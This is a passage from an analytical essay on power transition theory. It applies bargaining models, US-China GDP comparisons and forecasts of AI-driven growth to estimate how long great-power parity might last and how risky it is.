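where C is the cost of war and γ measures how fast power shifts. Suppose that war costs 2.5% of what a state could gain by having its way completely throughout the transition. With a slow shift (γ = 0.25), the declining state gives up resisting at −0.55, long before equality. With a shift twice as fast it gives up at −0.10, and with a very fast one (γ = 0.9) it is still willing to fight at 0.18, after its rival has passed it. A faster decline makes resistance more worthwhile because the concessions it would otherwise have to make grow more quickly.

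Kim and Morrow find that faster growth, by contrast, makes the rising state less willing to fight, while greater dissatisfaction, greater tolerance for risk and smaller losses from war make it more willing. A state that is gaining quickly can wait until its rival stops resisting and get what it wants without fighting. This agrees with Levy's objection to Organski and with Beckley's view that a rising power becomes more dangerous when its growth slows.

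War in the model requires both states to be willing to fight. Faster growth makes one state more willing and the other less, so it has no simple overall effect. However, Kim and Morrow's results for the rising state do not hold if the status quo gives it less than about a fifth of what is in dispute, which might be true of a challenger that is very unhappy with the existing order.

The model can't show whether a shorter transition is safer, because its transition always takes the same time. A higher growth rate in the model changes the balance of power further, but doesn't get the two states past parity sooner.

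In the lecture notes, whether a cautious or a reckless declining state resists for longer depends on which of two plausible formulas the modeller chooses for attitudes to risk. The effect of faster decline is the same under both formulas, so that finding is more reliable.

Kim and Morrow also argue that power transitions can't directly cause major wars. No state starts a war that it expects to be long and bloody, so leaders who foresaw a world war would avoid it. In their view, transitions cause small wars, and some of these grow when other great powers join in. The First World War, for instance, began with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Thirty Years' War with a revolt in Bohemia. Once many states are fighting, the two sides are more evenly matched, allies find it hard to agree on peace terms, and no outside power is left to end the war by threatening to intervene.

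This would explain why great-power wars are so much larger than anyone wanted, but it assumes that leaders correctly forecast shifts in power years ahead yet fail to foresee who will join a war they are about to start. Kim and Morrow's statistical analysis also indicates that researchers must include allies' support when they measure a state's strength.

### Shifts that states choose and hide

In the models so far, neither state chooses how fast it grows. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to risk war almost always come from a government's decision to build new military capabilities. Kocher illustrates the point with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both economies were growing quickly compared with America's, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and Washington did not treat them as security threats. Iran was not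 gaining on the United States economically, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would transform its position.

A military programme takes years to produce weapons. If the resulting shift in power would be large enough to be worth a war, a stronger state that can see the programme from the start can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, and a government that expects this will not begin. If the shift would be too small to be worth a war, the stronger state will let it happen. Debs and Monteiro conclude that a visible, slow-maturing military programme never leads to war, and that preventive war requires uncertainty about whether a rival is arming.

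Uncertainty can also lead to an attack on a state that isn't arming at all. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme. Some critics dispute that the administration was uncertain, and one replied to Kocher that officials had been told there were no such weapons. If the critics are right, Iraq is a poor example, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

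Kocher uses the theory to play down the danger of an American preventive war against China. China became a nuclear power in 1964, so that shift in power has already happened. A navy able to fight anywhere in the world would take decades to build, and the United States could watch it being built. But his argument depends on the United States being able to see a shift coming and having time to respond, and AI could weaken both conditions. Governments can see large data centres more easily than better algorithms, and faster development would leave them less time between noticing a programme and facing its results. The stronger state might have no time to attack, and the shift would then go ahead peacefully. Or it might decide that waiting for proof before attacking was too dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay applying Fearon's ideas to a race for superintelligence,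 concludes that hidden information and, above all, the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before either side develops it.

With AI, growth may also be harder to separate from military decisions. Japan's factories in the 1980s were not weapons, but the same AI systems could both raise a country's output and improve its armed forces. A rival would then find it harder to tell whether a surge in investment was a threat.

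States may disagree about which of them is declining. Levy points out that two states can each have a preventive motive if one misjudges the trend or they measure power differently. In 1870, France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. He suggests that in 1941 Japan saw that it was losing its regional superiority while the United States feared for its global position. Such disagreement can't arise in Powell's and Krainin's models, because both sides agree on the odds now and in every future year.

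None of this explains why a state that knows it is rising would attack. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that such states have every reason in Fearon's and Powell's models to keep the peace while their power grows, yet Germany and Japan went to war while they were still weaker and rising. They argue that earlier models leave out how the international economy affects growth. A rising state that depends on markets or materials under its rival's control can't be sure its power will keep growing, so it may be less willing to wait than the models imply.

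### Does nuclear parity keep the peace?

Organski developed his theory from wars fought without nuclear weapons. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, extended it to nuclear powers by assuming that leaders still weigh what they could gain against what they could lose at the margin, however terrible the total losses. They divide a transition into five stages:

| Stage | Balance of nuclear power | Expected outcome |
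|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dominant state overwhelmingly stronger | Challenger gives way |
| 2 | Dominant state somewhat stronger | Stable: challenger would resist an attack but does not start one |
| 3 | Parity | Mutual deterrence or war |
| 4 | Challenger somewhat stronger | Unstable: challenger attacks and dominant state may resist |
| 5 | Challenger overwhelmingly stronger | Dominant state gives way |

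Kugler and Zagare define parity here as mutual assured destruction, where each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Parity in this sense may arrive long before or long after the two economies reach equal size. A state that is only somewhat stronger could win a nuclear war but would suffer significant losses.

In Kugler and Zagare's model, what happens at parity depends on the leaders' attitudes to risk. They assume that risk-takers overestimate their own strength, cautious leaders underestimate it, and the rest judge it correctly. If neither leader is a risk-taker, deterrence holds. If a dissatisfied risk-taker faces a cautious leader, the cautious one gives in. War comes when a dissatisfied risk-taker challenges an opponent who is not cautious, wrongly expecting that opponent to back down. Kugler and Zagare think most leaders of major powers are not risk-takers, so parity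 usually passes peacefully. On this view, one reason to prefer a short period of nuclear parity is that a risk-taking leader might take office in any extra year.

The opposing view goes back to Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1946 that the destruction a nuclear war would cause would deter anyone from starting one. In a later version, described by the American think tank Defense Priorities, nobody can win a nuclear war in any reasonable sense once the loser can still do unacceptable damage to the winner. In Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito's model, the danger comes earlier, when arsenals are small or one-sided and a first strike might succeed. Once each side can inflict enough destruction on the other, the two states enter what Intriligator and Brito call a cone of stable mutual deterrence. They think the United States and the Soviet Union reached it in about 1974. On this view, parity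 is the safe part of a transition, and leaving it quickly would be dangerous, for instance if one side built an effective missile defence.

Powell's condition similarly implies that if war destroys at least half of what the two states are fighting over, no shift in power, however fast, can make war unavoidable. In that case d/(1 − d) is at least 1, and the rising state's chance of winning can't increase by more than 1. An all-out nuclear war would surely be that destructive.

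The Cold War does not settle which of the two views is right. Kugler and Zagare point out that the periods Intriligator and Brito consider unstable passed without a nuclear war. The Soviet Union did not strike China's small arsenal during their quarrel, although it was far stronger and hardly satisfied with the situation. Kugler and Zagare's own theory explains the peace before 1974 by American superiority, but it fits Soviet restraint less well, because they accept that a dissatisfied stronger state may attack. The peace after 1974 fits both Brodie's view and theirs, since they expect parity to be peaceful unless a risk-taker is in charge.

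Kugler and Zagare's model also leaves out the motive central to Powell's, the fear of future decline. They treat the second stage as stable because a satisfied dominant state has no reason to attack. But a dominant state that is satisfied now might still launch a preventive war if it expects to lose its position. Leaders in their model compare outcomes at the current balance of power, so the speed of the transition can't affect what they do.

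Nuclear weapons therefore weaken the case for preventive war only if leaders expect the war to become very destructive. A government might instead believe that it could keep the fighting limited, or that new technology, including AI, would let it disarm its rival first. It would then expect a smaller loss from war, and a rapid shift in power could again give it a reason to attack.

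## Growth data and forecasts on whether AI favours the United States or China

The bargaining models assume that the balance of power and its future path are known, but analysts disagree about both for the United States and China. China is still well short of parity by some measures of power and already past it by others, and most forecasts of AI's effect on growth leave China out.

### Is China below, at or beyond parity?

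In its October forecasts, the International Monetary Fund expects American GDP to be $32.64 trillion in 2026 and China's to be $21.55 trillion at market exchange rates (Voronoi, *The $128 Trillion Global Economy*, 2026). China's economy would then be 66% as large as America's, below the 80% at which parity begins.

Prices are lower in China, so a yuan buys more there than its dollar value would buy in the United States. Economists adjust for this by comparing GDP at purchasing power parity, which is unrelated to parity between states. By this measure, according to the IMF (2026), China produced 19.6% of world output in 2025 and the United States produced 14.6%. That makes China's economy 134% the size of America's, above the 120% at which parity ends.

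| Measure | China as a share of the United States | Position |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2026 | 66% | Below parity |
| The same, if the yuan rose by 30–35% | 86–89% | At parity |
| GDP at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 134% | Beyond parity |
| CINC | Level in 2004, well ahead since | Beyond parity |

China leads on CINC because steel production, energy use and urban population make up half the score, and all three have grown much faster in China than in the United States since 2004.

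In *Europe, the US, and China*, Frankel (2026) defends comparing the two economies at market exchange rates. If the two countries compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island, they bid in dollars and yuan at the current rate, and low prices inside China don't help Beijing. His other examples, which include sanctions and trade negotiations, are also ways to exert influence short of war. In a war, much would depend on soldiers, ships and missiles that China pays for at home in yuan. Purchasing power is a better guide to those, except where the weapons need imported parts.

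Frankel was answering Paul Krugman, who prefers purchasing power because exchange rates fluctuate from year to year. Krugman (2026) also accepts that the right measure depends on how one thinks power works. Frankel replies that estimates of purchasing power, which rely on price surveys taken only every few years, fluctuate too. The last four surveys changed the estimate of China's GDP by −40%, +21%, −16% and +5%. Another 16% cut would lower China's 134% to about 113%, inside the parity window, and a 40% cut would lower it to about 80%, the bottom edge of the window.

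Market exchange rates have a similar weakness if the yuan is too cheap. In *The World Should Not Ignore China's Undervalued Currency*, Setser (2026) estimates from the IMF's calculations that it is undervalued by roughly 20%, or by 30–35% after correcting for gold imports and misreported investment income. A 20% rise in the yuan would make China's economy 79% as large as America's, and a 30–35% rise would bring it to parity without any increase in output. These comparisons are rough because the IMF measures the yuan against the currencies of all China's trading partners, not just the dollar, and because a much stronger yuan would hurt Chinese exports.

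China is still growing faster on either measure. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* put American growth per person at 1.5% in 2025, and total growth was somewhat higher because the population also grew. According to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the IMF expects China to grow by 4.5% in 2026, after 5% in 2025, and the United States by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. The gap in 2026 is about 2.2 points. If the ratio of Chinese to American GDP at market rates rose at that pace, China would reach 80% of American GDP in about nine years.

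But the ratio of China's GDP to US GDP at market exchange rates doesn't have to follow real growth. It was around three-quarters in 2021 and has fallen since, even though China's real output grew faster, because the yuan weakened and prices rose much more in the United States. Frankel thinks it's now possible that China won't pass the United States for many decades, if ever, citing China's shrinking population, slower productivity growth and doubts about its official statistics.

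By Frankel's account, China overtook the United States at purchasing power in 2017. The ratio must have risen by about 3.7% a year to go from 100% to 134% in eight years, so China would have left the parity window in about 2022. If purchasing power is the right measure, the period that Organski's followers consider most dangerous has ended without the two countries fighting, whereas if market rates are right, that period hasn't begun.

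### What the growth forecasts assume

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth. They range from almost no effect to growth of 30% a year, and much of the spread comes from the choice of method.

The most cautious forecasts come from adding up the savings on individual tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the American economy. He assumed that within ten years firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, and that automation would cut the labour cost of each by 27%. Since labour is only part of total cost, productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07% a year.

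Other forecasters put different numbers into a similar calculation. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates 0.15 points a year, and the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates about 1.5. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also used a different method, estimating how much AI would add if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s (1.3 points a year) or of computers in the United States around 2000 (0.8).

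Task-based estimates look too low for two reasons. Acemoglu took his figure for exposed tasks from a 2023 study, and AI can do far more now than it could then. The method also counts savings on existing work but leaves out new products and faster research. Still, American growth has not visibly sped up. The IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting damage from expensive oil and gas, but much of that boom is spending on chips and equipment, which doesn't show that other industries have become more productive.

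Sytsma (2025) tries to include AI's effect on research in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the American research organisation RAND. He simulates two versions of an economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them, so the number of people limits how fast new ideas arrive. In "Agent World", AI can do any job, and firms can make as many copies as their computing power allows to work in factories or laboratories.

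Sytsma ran the model many times with different assumptions. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, and its economy was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median difference was only 2.6 points, because a few simulations with explosive growth pull up the average. A steady lead of 3.8 points would make Agent World's economy only about twice as large after twenty years.

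Sytsma acknowledges that he partly built this result into the model, because Tool World keeps a human bottleneck that Agent World removes. He also assumes that developers solve the safety problems and that the transition costs little. The difference in growth between the two worlds depended most on how much computing power it takes to run an AI agent and how much the economy invests in computing, and this finding is more useful for comparing countries. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

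Explosive-growth models go further by letting machines replace nearly all human labour. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computation they require and assume that AI automates the least demanding first. If AI can do all of them within twenty years, output grows by about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%. In GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI, investors put much of the world's output into computing power, which automates more tasks and produces more output to invest. With the model's standard settings, growth reaches 30% a year by 2035.

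Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. The model also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a fifth of everything it produced. Actual investment was far lower, so the model leaves out things that hold investors back, such as doubt about whether the technology will be profitable.

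| Forecast | Method | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Savings on tasks | 0.07 points a year |
| Penn Wharton | Savings on tasks | 0.15 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Comparison with electricity and computers | 0.8–1.3 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs | Savings on tasks | About 1.5 points a year |
| Sytsma | Simulated economy | 3.8 points a year between Agent World and Tool World |
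| Korinek and Suh | Full automation within 20 years | Total growth of about 18% a year |
| GATE | Output reinvested in computing power | Total growth of 30% a year by 2035 |

None of these forecasts compares the United States with China. Only a few of the others in Cunningham's list give separate estimates for different countries. The OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50% less in several other G7 countries. IMF economists found even wider differences within Europe, with gains in Luxembourg more than four times those in Romania. In both studies, countries gain more if they specialise in finance and other office work. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye's model covers both the United States and China, but its results depend heavily on the pace of automation.

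The OECD's reasoning implies that the United States should gain more than China, because manufacturing is a larger part of China's economy. This might not change the transition much. If AI added 1.3 points to American growth and half as much to China's, the growth gap would shrink from 2.2 points to about 1.5, and China would still be catching up. But if the United States became what Sytsma calls an Agent World and China remained a Tool World, the United States would pull away by about 1.6% a year. However, Sytsma was comparing two policies for one economy, and China has no obvious reason to choose the slower one.

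### Investment, adoption and manufacturing

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, asks whether AI will repeat the Great Divergence, in which the industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world during the Industrial Revolution. The paper identifies clear leaders in AI investment, performance and adoption, and says that many of the measures double every few months. It also argues for the Trump administration's policies, so its confidence in an American victory is weak evidence.

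If a second divergence comes, the United States and China could both pull ahead of other countries while staying fairly close to each other. The IMF reports that the two together account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. Such a divergence would make world politics more like the two-power contest in which Copeland thinks parity is most dangerous.

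The United States is ahead of China in money and computing power. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although these figures leave out Chinese state funding. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15%. If Sytsma is right about the importance of computing power, the lead in it is America's greatest advantage.

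The United States' lead in AI models is much smaller. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. Companies don't release everything they have, so the public gap is only a rough guide to the real one. But if the public gap is about right, China now has most of the capabilities that American AI had within the past year, and a country's growth will depend more on how widely its firms use AI than on whether it has the best model.

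The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a historical case for this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the most important technologies, such as electricity and computing, have uses in almost every industry, and that the country that spreads them most widely gains most. Many other scholars think a country rises by inventing and dominating new industries. Before 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States did better at spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering through its economy. Later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and several kinds of computer chip, but American firms made more use of computers.

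Ding thinks the most important thing is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local needs, not a few brilliant inventors. He has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so people who judge its rise by its patents and scientific papers overestimate it. This suggests that the United States will gain more from AI even if its models are only slightly better.

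Ding's three cases took decades, however. Goldman Sachs likewise expects productivity to take off about twenty years after a breakthrough, when half of businesses have adopted it. AI might spread faster, because it needs less new equipment than electricity did and can help firms work out how to use it. If AI systems could do the work of ordinary engineers, a shortage of such engineers would hold a country back less.

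China's main advantage is in manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics found that factories in China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. As long as AI mainly does office work, the United States should benefit more, for the reasons the OECD gives. If AI becomes good at running factories, building robots and designing products, China could gain more because it has more factories to improve. AI might then favour the United States first and China later, and forecasts based on office work would be a poor guide to the balance between them in the 2030s.

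### Could the leader outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a much larger shift, asking whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. Davidson argues that the larger one would instead grow faster once AI and robots could do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. An economy two-thirds as large as its rival grows two-thirds as fast, so it falls further behind each year, and the difference in growth rates keeps widening.

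Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. The United States has only about a quarter of world GDP, and the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they formed a bloc. One country can therefore outgrow the world only if it first gets above half of world GDP. Davidson thinks this is plausible for the country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. China could also pass half, especially if advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

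No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips require machines and materials from many places. Davidson accepts that a leader that suddenly stopped trading would lose perhaps two-thirds of its output at first. But if its economy was doubling every year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also cut its trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to cut it.

Davidson's main reservation is technological diffusion, the spread of technology from the country that invents it to others. Copying is usually easier than inventing, which partly explains why Japan and China could grow so much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Davidson points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how the model improved with more computation,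 and that alone made it easier for others to build similar systems. Foreign companies can also train their own models on the output of any AI they can pay to use.

Davidson also expects AI companies to spread their technology for profit. AI can supply abundant mental work, but turning that into goods takes factories, materials and, for a while, manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. He imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. These robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that American companies badly wanted to make.

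He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their current chip export controls. He calls the conclusion tentative and says he is least sure about diffusion.

The result of Davidson's simplest model also depends on the measure of economic size. If the larger economy wins, the United States wins at market exchange rates and China wins at purchasing power parity. Neither measure quite fits, because chips sell at world prices, which a cheap yuan makes expensive for China, while electricity, construction and engineers cost less there. The outcome would depend on which of these inputs was scarcest.

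If Davidson is right that technology spreads easily, AI could raise growth in both countries without much changing the relative size of their economies. Two states near parity could then stay there for a long time, however fast they grew. If one government managed to stop the technology from spreading to the other, relative size would change quickly, and the government falling behind would have good reason to fear it could never catch up.

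### Would GDP still measure power?

GDP reflects two of power transition theory's three sources of power, population and productivity, but leaves out political capacity. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a preprint from August 2026, argues that AI acts on all three and criticizes scholars who treat it as a single capability or as a matter for one sector of the economy. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate which country gains, but the IMF's figures can show what is at stake in population and productivity.

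China has 17.5% of the world's people and the United States has 4.3%, so China's population is about four times as large. At purchasing power parity, China's output per person is about a third of the US level, which is why its total output is now 134% of the US total. Organski based his early expectation of China's rise on the same arithmetic.

If AI and robots did most of the work, China would lose most of the benefit of its larger population. But machines could also replace the workers it is losing as its population shrinks, solving one of its greatest problems. Modest automation might therefore help China, while complete automation would remove the reason to expect a more populous country to overtake a less populous one.

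AI could strengthen political capacity by helping officials collect taxes, detect fraud and monitor the public. But it could also weaken that capacity if wages collapsed as far as Korinek and Suh suggest, because any government that relies on taxing wages would lose much of its income unless it found a way to tax the owners of machines. A country could then have a fast-growing economy but a government short of money, and under power transition theory it would be weaker than its GDP implied.

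GDP could also become misleading because it values things at their prices. Suppose AI cuts the price of a piece of engineering advice from $1,000 to $1 and a country produces a hundred times as much of it. The country now spends $100 on the advice instead of $1,000, so this part of its GDP shrinks, although its engineers can design far more weapons. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but this is hard for products that are new or rapidly improving. Penn Wharton's forecast leaves such changes out.

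In Davidson's example of the German factories, GDP could also overstate what Germany can do without American consent. GDP counts what a country produces on its own territory, so the robots' output would add to German GDP even if an American company controlled the AI that ran them. In peacetime, Germany might keep most of the profit if American companies competed hard to sell their services. In a crisis, the American government might be able to order those companies to switch the AI off.

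GDP also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. This matters more as machines take over work from people, because AI chips go out of date within a few years. If a country spent a third of its output on replacing chips and robots, that third would not be available for its armed forces. Surplus domestic product already excludes the cost of keeping people alive, and researchers could extend it to exclude the cost of keeping machines running.

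An analyst following the balance between the United States and China could track computing power and electricity supply alongside GDP, but these two measures would again put different countries ahead. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States but has far less computing power.

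## Calculating how long parity would last under faster growth

With any measure of power, an analyst can use simple arithmetic to calculate how long parity would last for a given growth gap. Estimating the risk of war during that period requires further assumptions, so the results are illustrations of an argument rather than forecasts.

### From growth gap to years at parity

Suppose the challenger has r₀ times the dominant state's power today and the growth gap is g. After t years the ratio is r₀e^(gt). To go from 0.8 to 1.2 the ratio must grow by half, because 1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5. The parity window therefore lasts

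t = ln(1.5)/g ≈ 0.405/g.

| Growth gap | Years at parity | From 80% to overtaking | From overtaking to 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 20.3 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| 5% a year | 8.1 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 10% a year | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 20% a year | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The length of the window depends only on the difference between the two growth rates. If AI raised growth to 30% a year in one country and 32% in the other, the window would still last about 20 years, but each economy would double about nine times before it closed. In the LessWrong post *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, owencb (2024) argued that much faster technological progress, including in weapons, would change or remove some of the conditions that now keep the peace. If so, anyone who thinks parity is dangerous should worry a good deal about AI that speeds up both countries' growth equally, because the countries would spend just as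 long near parity but face far more military change each year.

The limits of 80% and 120% are a convention. In Fogg's data, the risk of war fell slowly as two states moved away from equality, which suggested to him that parity may cover a fairly wide range. If the danger began when the challenger was half as strong as the dominant state and lasted until it was twice as strong, the window would be 1.39/g, or 69 years at a gap of 2% and 14 years at 10%. Faster growth would still shorten the window in the same proportion, but the window would last longer than a year or two.

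Kim and Morrow count allies' support as part of a state's strength. If the strength of the dominant state's allies stayed a fixed multiple of its own, including them would delay the period near parity without changing its length.

A delay between economic and military growth matters more. Suppose a country's military power lags its output by five years. With a growth gap of 2%, the two states reach military parity five years after economic parity, and the two windows overlap for 15 years. With a gap of 20%, the economic window closes after two years and the military one opens three years later. By then the challenger has more than twice the dominant state's output, but only 80% of its military power. The whole episode, from the start of economic parity to the end of military parity, shrinks from 25 years to seven, a much smaller reduction than the tenfold one in the table.

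### Two states that overtook Britain

The shares of great-power output that Kugler and Organski printed in their 1989 review give growth gaps for two well-known cases. Germany gained on Britain by about 2% a year from 1900 to 1913. At that rate the parity window lasts 20 years. If Germany drew level just before the First World War, it had been in the window for about eleven years and had about nine left. The United States pulled away from Britain by about 3.8% a year in the 1870s, which gives a window of under eleven years, and the two did not fight.

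The slower transition ended in war and the faster one did not, which fits Alsharabati's argument. But if speed made no difference and only one of the two ended in war, there would still be a 50% chance that it was the slower one. Organski's followers also count the United States as satisfied and Germany as dissatisfied, a difference that is decisive in power transition theory. And Prussia gained on France in iron and steel by about 7% a year in the 1860s, faster than in either of these transitions, and went to war in 1870.

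Even if Alsharabati is right, the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose Britain and Germany faced a constant yearly risk that added up to a 30% chance of war over their 20 years. The same yearly risk over the shorter American window would add up to about 17%. A researcher would need well over a hundred independent transitions at each speed to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

### From years at parity to the risk of war

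If the risk of war in each year of parity is h, the chance of at least one war in L years is 1 − (1 − h)^L. If h is 1%, that chance is about 18% over 20 years and about 4% over four years. On these assumptions, raising the growth gap from 2% to 10% shortens parity from 20 years to four and cuts the risk of war during parity by more than three-quarters.

The 1% figure is a guess, though not an absurd one. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, or about 0.55% a year if spread evenly. That estimate covers four countries (the United States, China, India and Russia), so the average risk for any one pair would be lower, but someone who believes power transition theory would expect the risk during years of parity to be well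 above average.

The larger uncertainty is whether h, the yearly risk, stays the same when power shifts faster. If a fivefold increase in the growth gap also raises h fivefold, to 5%, the shorter window doesn't lower the total risk, which is about 19% over four years. If h rises tenfold, the total is 34%.

When the yearly risk h is small, the total risk is about h times the length of the window, or h × 0.405/g, where g is the growth gap. A faster transition is therefore safer if the yearly risk rises by a smaller proportion than the gap, and more dangerous if it rises by a larger one. The next table starts from a yearly risk of 1% at a gap of 2%.

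| How the yearly risk responds to the gap | Yearly risk at a 10% gap | Total risk, 2% gap | Total risk, 5% gap | Total risk, 10% gap | Total risk, 20% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1% | 18% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| With its square root | 2.2% | 18% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| In proportion | 5% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| With its 1.5th power | 11% | 18% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

If risk rises in proportion to the gap, each transition carries the same total risk, however long it takes. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Fogg's results are compatible with either a fall or a rise in total risk, depending on which of his regressions one uses, and almost all the historical evidence comes from gaps well below 10%.

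The comparison between 18% and 4% also overstates the benefit of faster growth, because it ignores the years after parity ends. Two states that spend four years at parity instead of 20 still face some risk of war in the other 16. If that risk is 0.5% a year, the chance of war over the full 20 years falls from 18% to 11%, about half the improvement that the simple comparison suggests.

### The case for helping the challenger along

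In a September 2022 comment on poppinfresh's post, a reader called Arepo quoted a book's footnote, according to which some researchers believe that equality of capabilities, not the process leading to it, raises the risk of war. Arepo reasoned that if this is true and China is overtaking the United States, policies to boost China's growth would reduce the risk of conflict by shortening the period of equality.

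The reasoning is valid, but both premises must be true for the conclusion to hold. In the great-power tables, pairs at parity without an overtaking fought no more often than unequal pairs, which is evidence against the idea that equality is the problem. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, the longer study behind the post, also finds that periods when one state is growing faster than the global leader seem particularly dangerous, which suggests that the danger comes from the process of catching up.

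The premise that China will overtake the United States anyway matters just as much. Suppose faster growth would make parity certain but cut the total risk of the transition from 18% to 4%. If China's chance of reaching parity without faster growth were below about 22%, faster growth would increase the expected danger, because it would create a transition that probably would not have happened. Frankel's doubts about whether China will ever pass the United States at market exchange rates are therefore relevant to the argument.

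No government has a policy that could add eight percentage points to another country's growth. If trade and investment policy could raise the growth gap from 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points, the dangerous period would shrink from about 18 years to 16. If the risk of war is a constant 1% a year, the total risk would fall from 17% to 15%. That reduction would be worthwhile, but parity would also arrive about a year sooner.

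Faster growth would also have to last until China had passed through the parity window to shorten the time spent there. If a boom took China from 66% of American output to 98% in four years and then ended, with both countries growing equally afterwards, they would stay near parity indefinitely. If parity is dangerous, that is a reason only to avoid approaching it slowly. It supports keeping China below 80% of American output just as well as it supports faster growth, since staying below that level would avoid the parity window altogether.

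### Three paths from the present ratio

AI could speed up growth in the challenger, the dominant state, or one and then the other. Each path starts with the challenger at 66% of the dominant state's output, roughly China's position at market exchange rates. For comparison, the table below includes steady catch-up at the present growth gap of about 2.2%.

- **The challenger accelerates.** The gap rises to 10% a year and stays there until the challenger has passed 120%.
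- **The dominant state accelerates.** It pulls away by 10% a year for five years, which cuts the ratio to 40%, and the two then grow equally.
- **The dominant state accelerates first and the challenger later.** The ratio falls to 40% in the same way, but the challenger then catches up by 15% a year until it has passed 120%.

These gaps are large. Poppinfresh put the probability at about 60% that the United States, China and India will each grow by an average of 1% to 8% a year until 2100. Even if one country averaged 8% and another 1%, the gap would be seven percentage points and the window would last just under six years.

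The table compares the paths under different assumptions about what causes the danger. In the first risk column, the yearly risk is 1% at parity and zero otherwise. In the other two, the risk depends on how fast the ratio is changing in either direction, whether or not the countries are at parity. The yearly risk at the present gap is lower in those two columns, and is set so that steady catch-up carries the same 17% total risk in all three.

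| Path | Years until 80% | Years at parity | Risk if parity is the danger | Risk in proportion to speed | Risk with the 1.5th power of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady catch-up | 8.7 | 18.4 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Challenger accelerates | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4% | 17% | 33% |
| Dominant state accelerates | Never | 0 | 0% | 14% | 28% |
| Dominant state first, challenger later | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3% | 39% | 70% |

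The highest figures come from extrapolating an assumed curve far beyond any historical growth gap, and nuclear deterrence might well keep the real risk much lower. The order of the paths within each column is more informative than the percentages, although it also depends on the assumptions.

If the danger lies in years of uncertainty near equality, as Reed and Alsharabati argue, steady catch-up is the most dangerous path and all three kinds of acceleration reduce the risk. Organski and Kugler's 20 cases give less reason to welcome acceleration, because all five wars among them came with an overtaking, and a challenger that accelerates still overtakes, but does so sooner.

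If the bargaining models are right, a challenger's acceleration is worrying, because Krainin's result implies that the same shift in power is more likely to cause war when it takes fewer years. The acceleration would also cut the warning time before parity from almost nine years to two, which is too little to rebuild an industry and perhaps too little to gain new allies. Fogg adds that a state that expects to overtake its rival soon will resist negotiating now because it can hope for better terms later.

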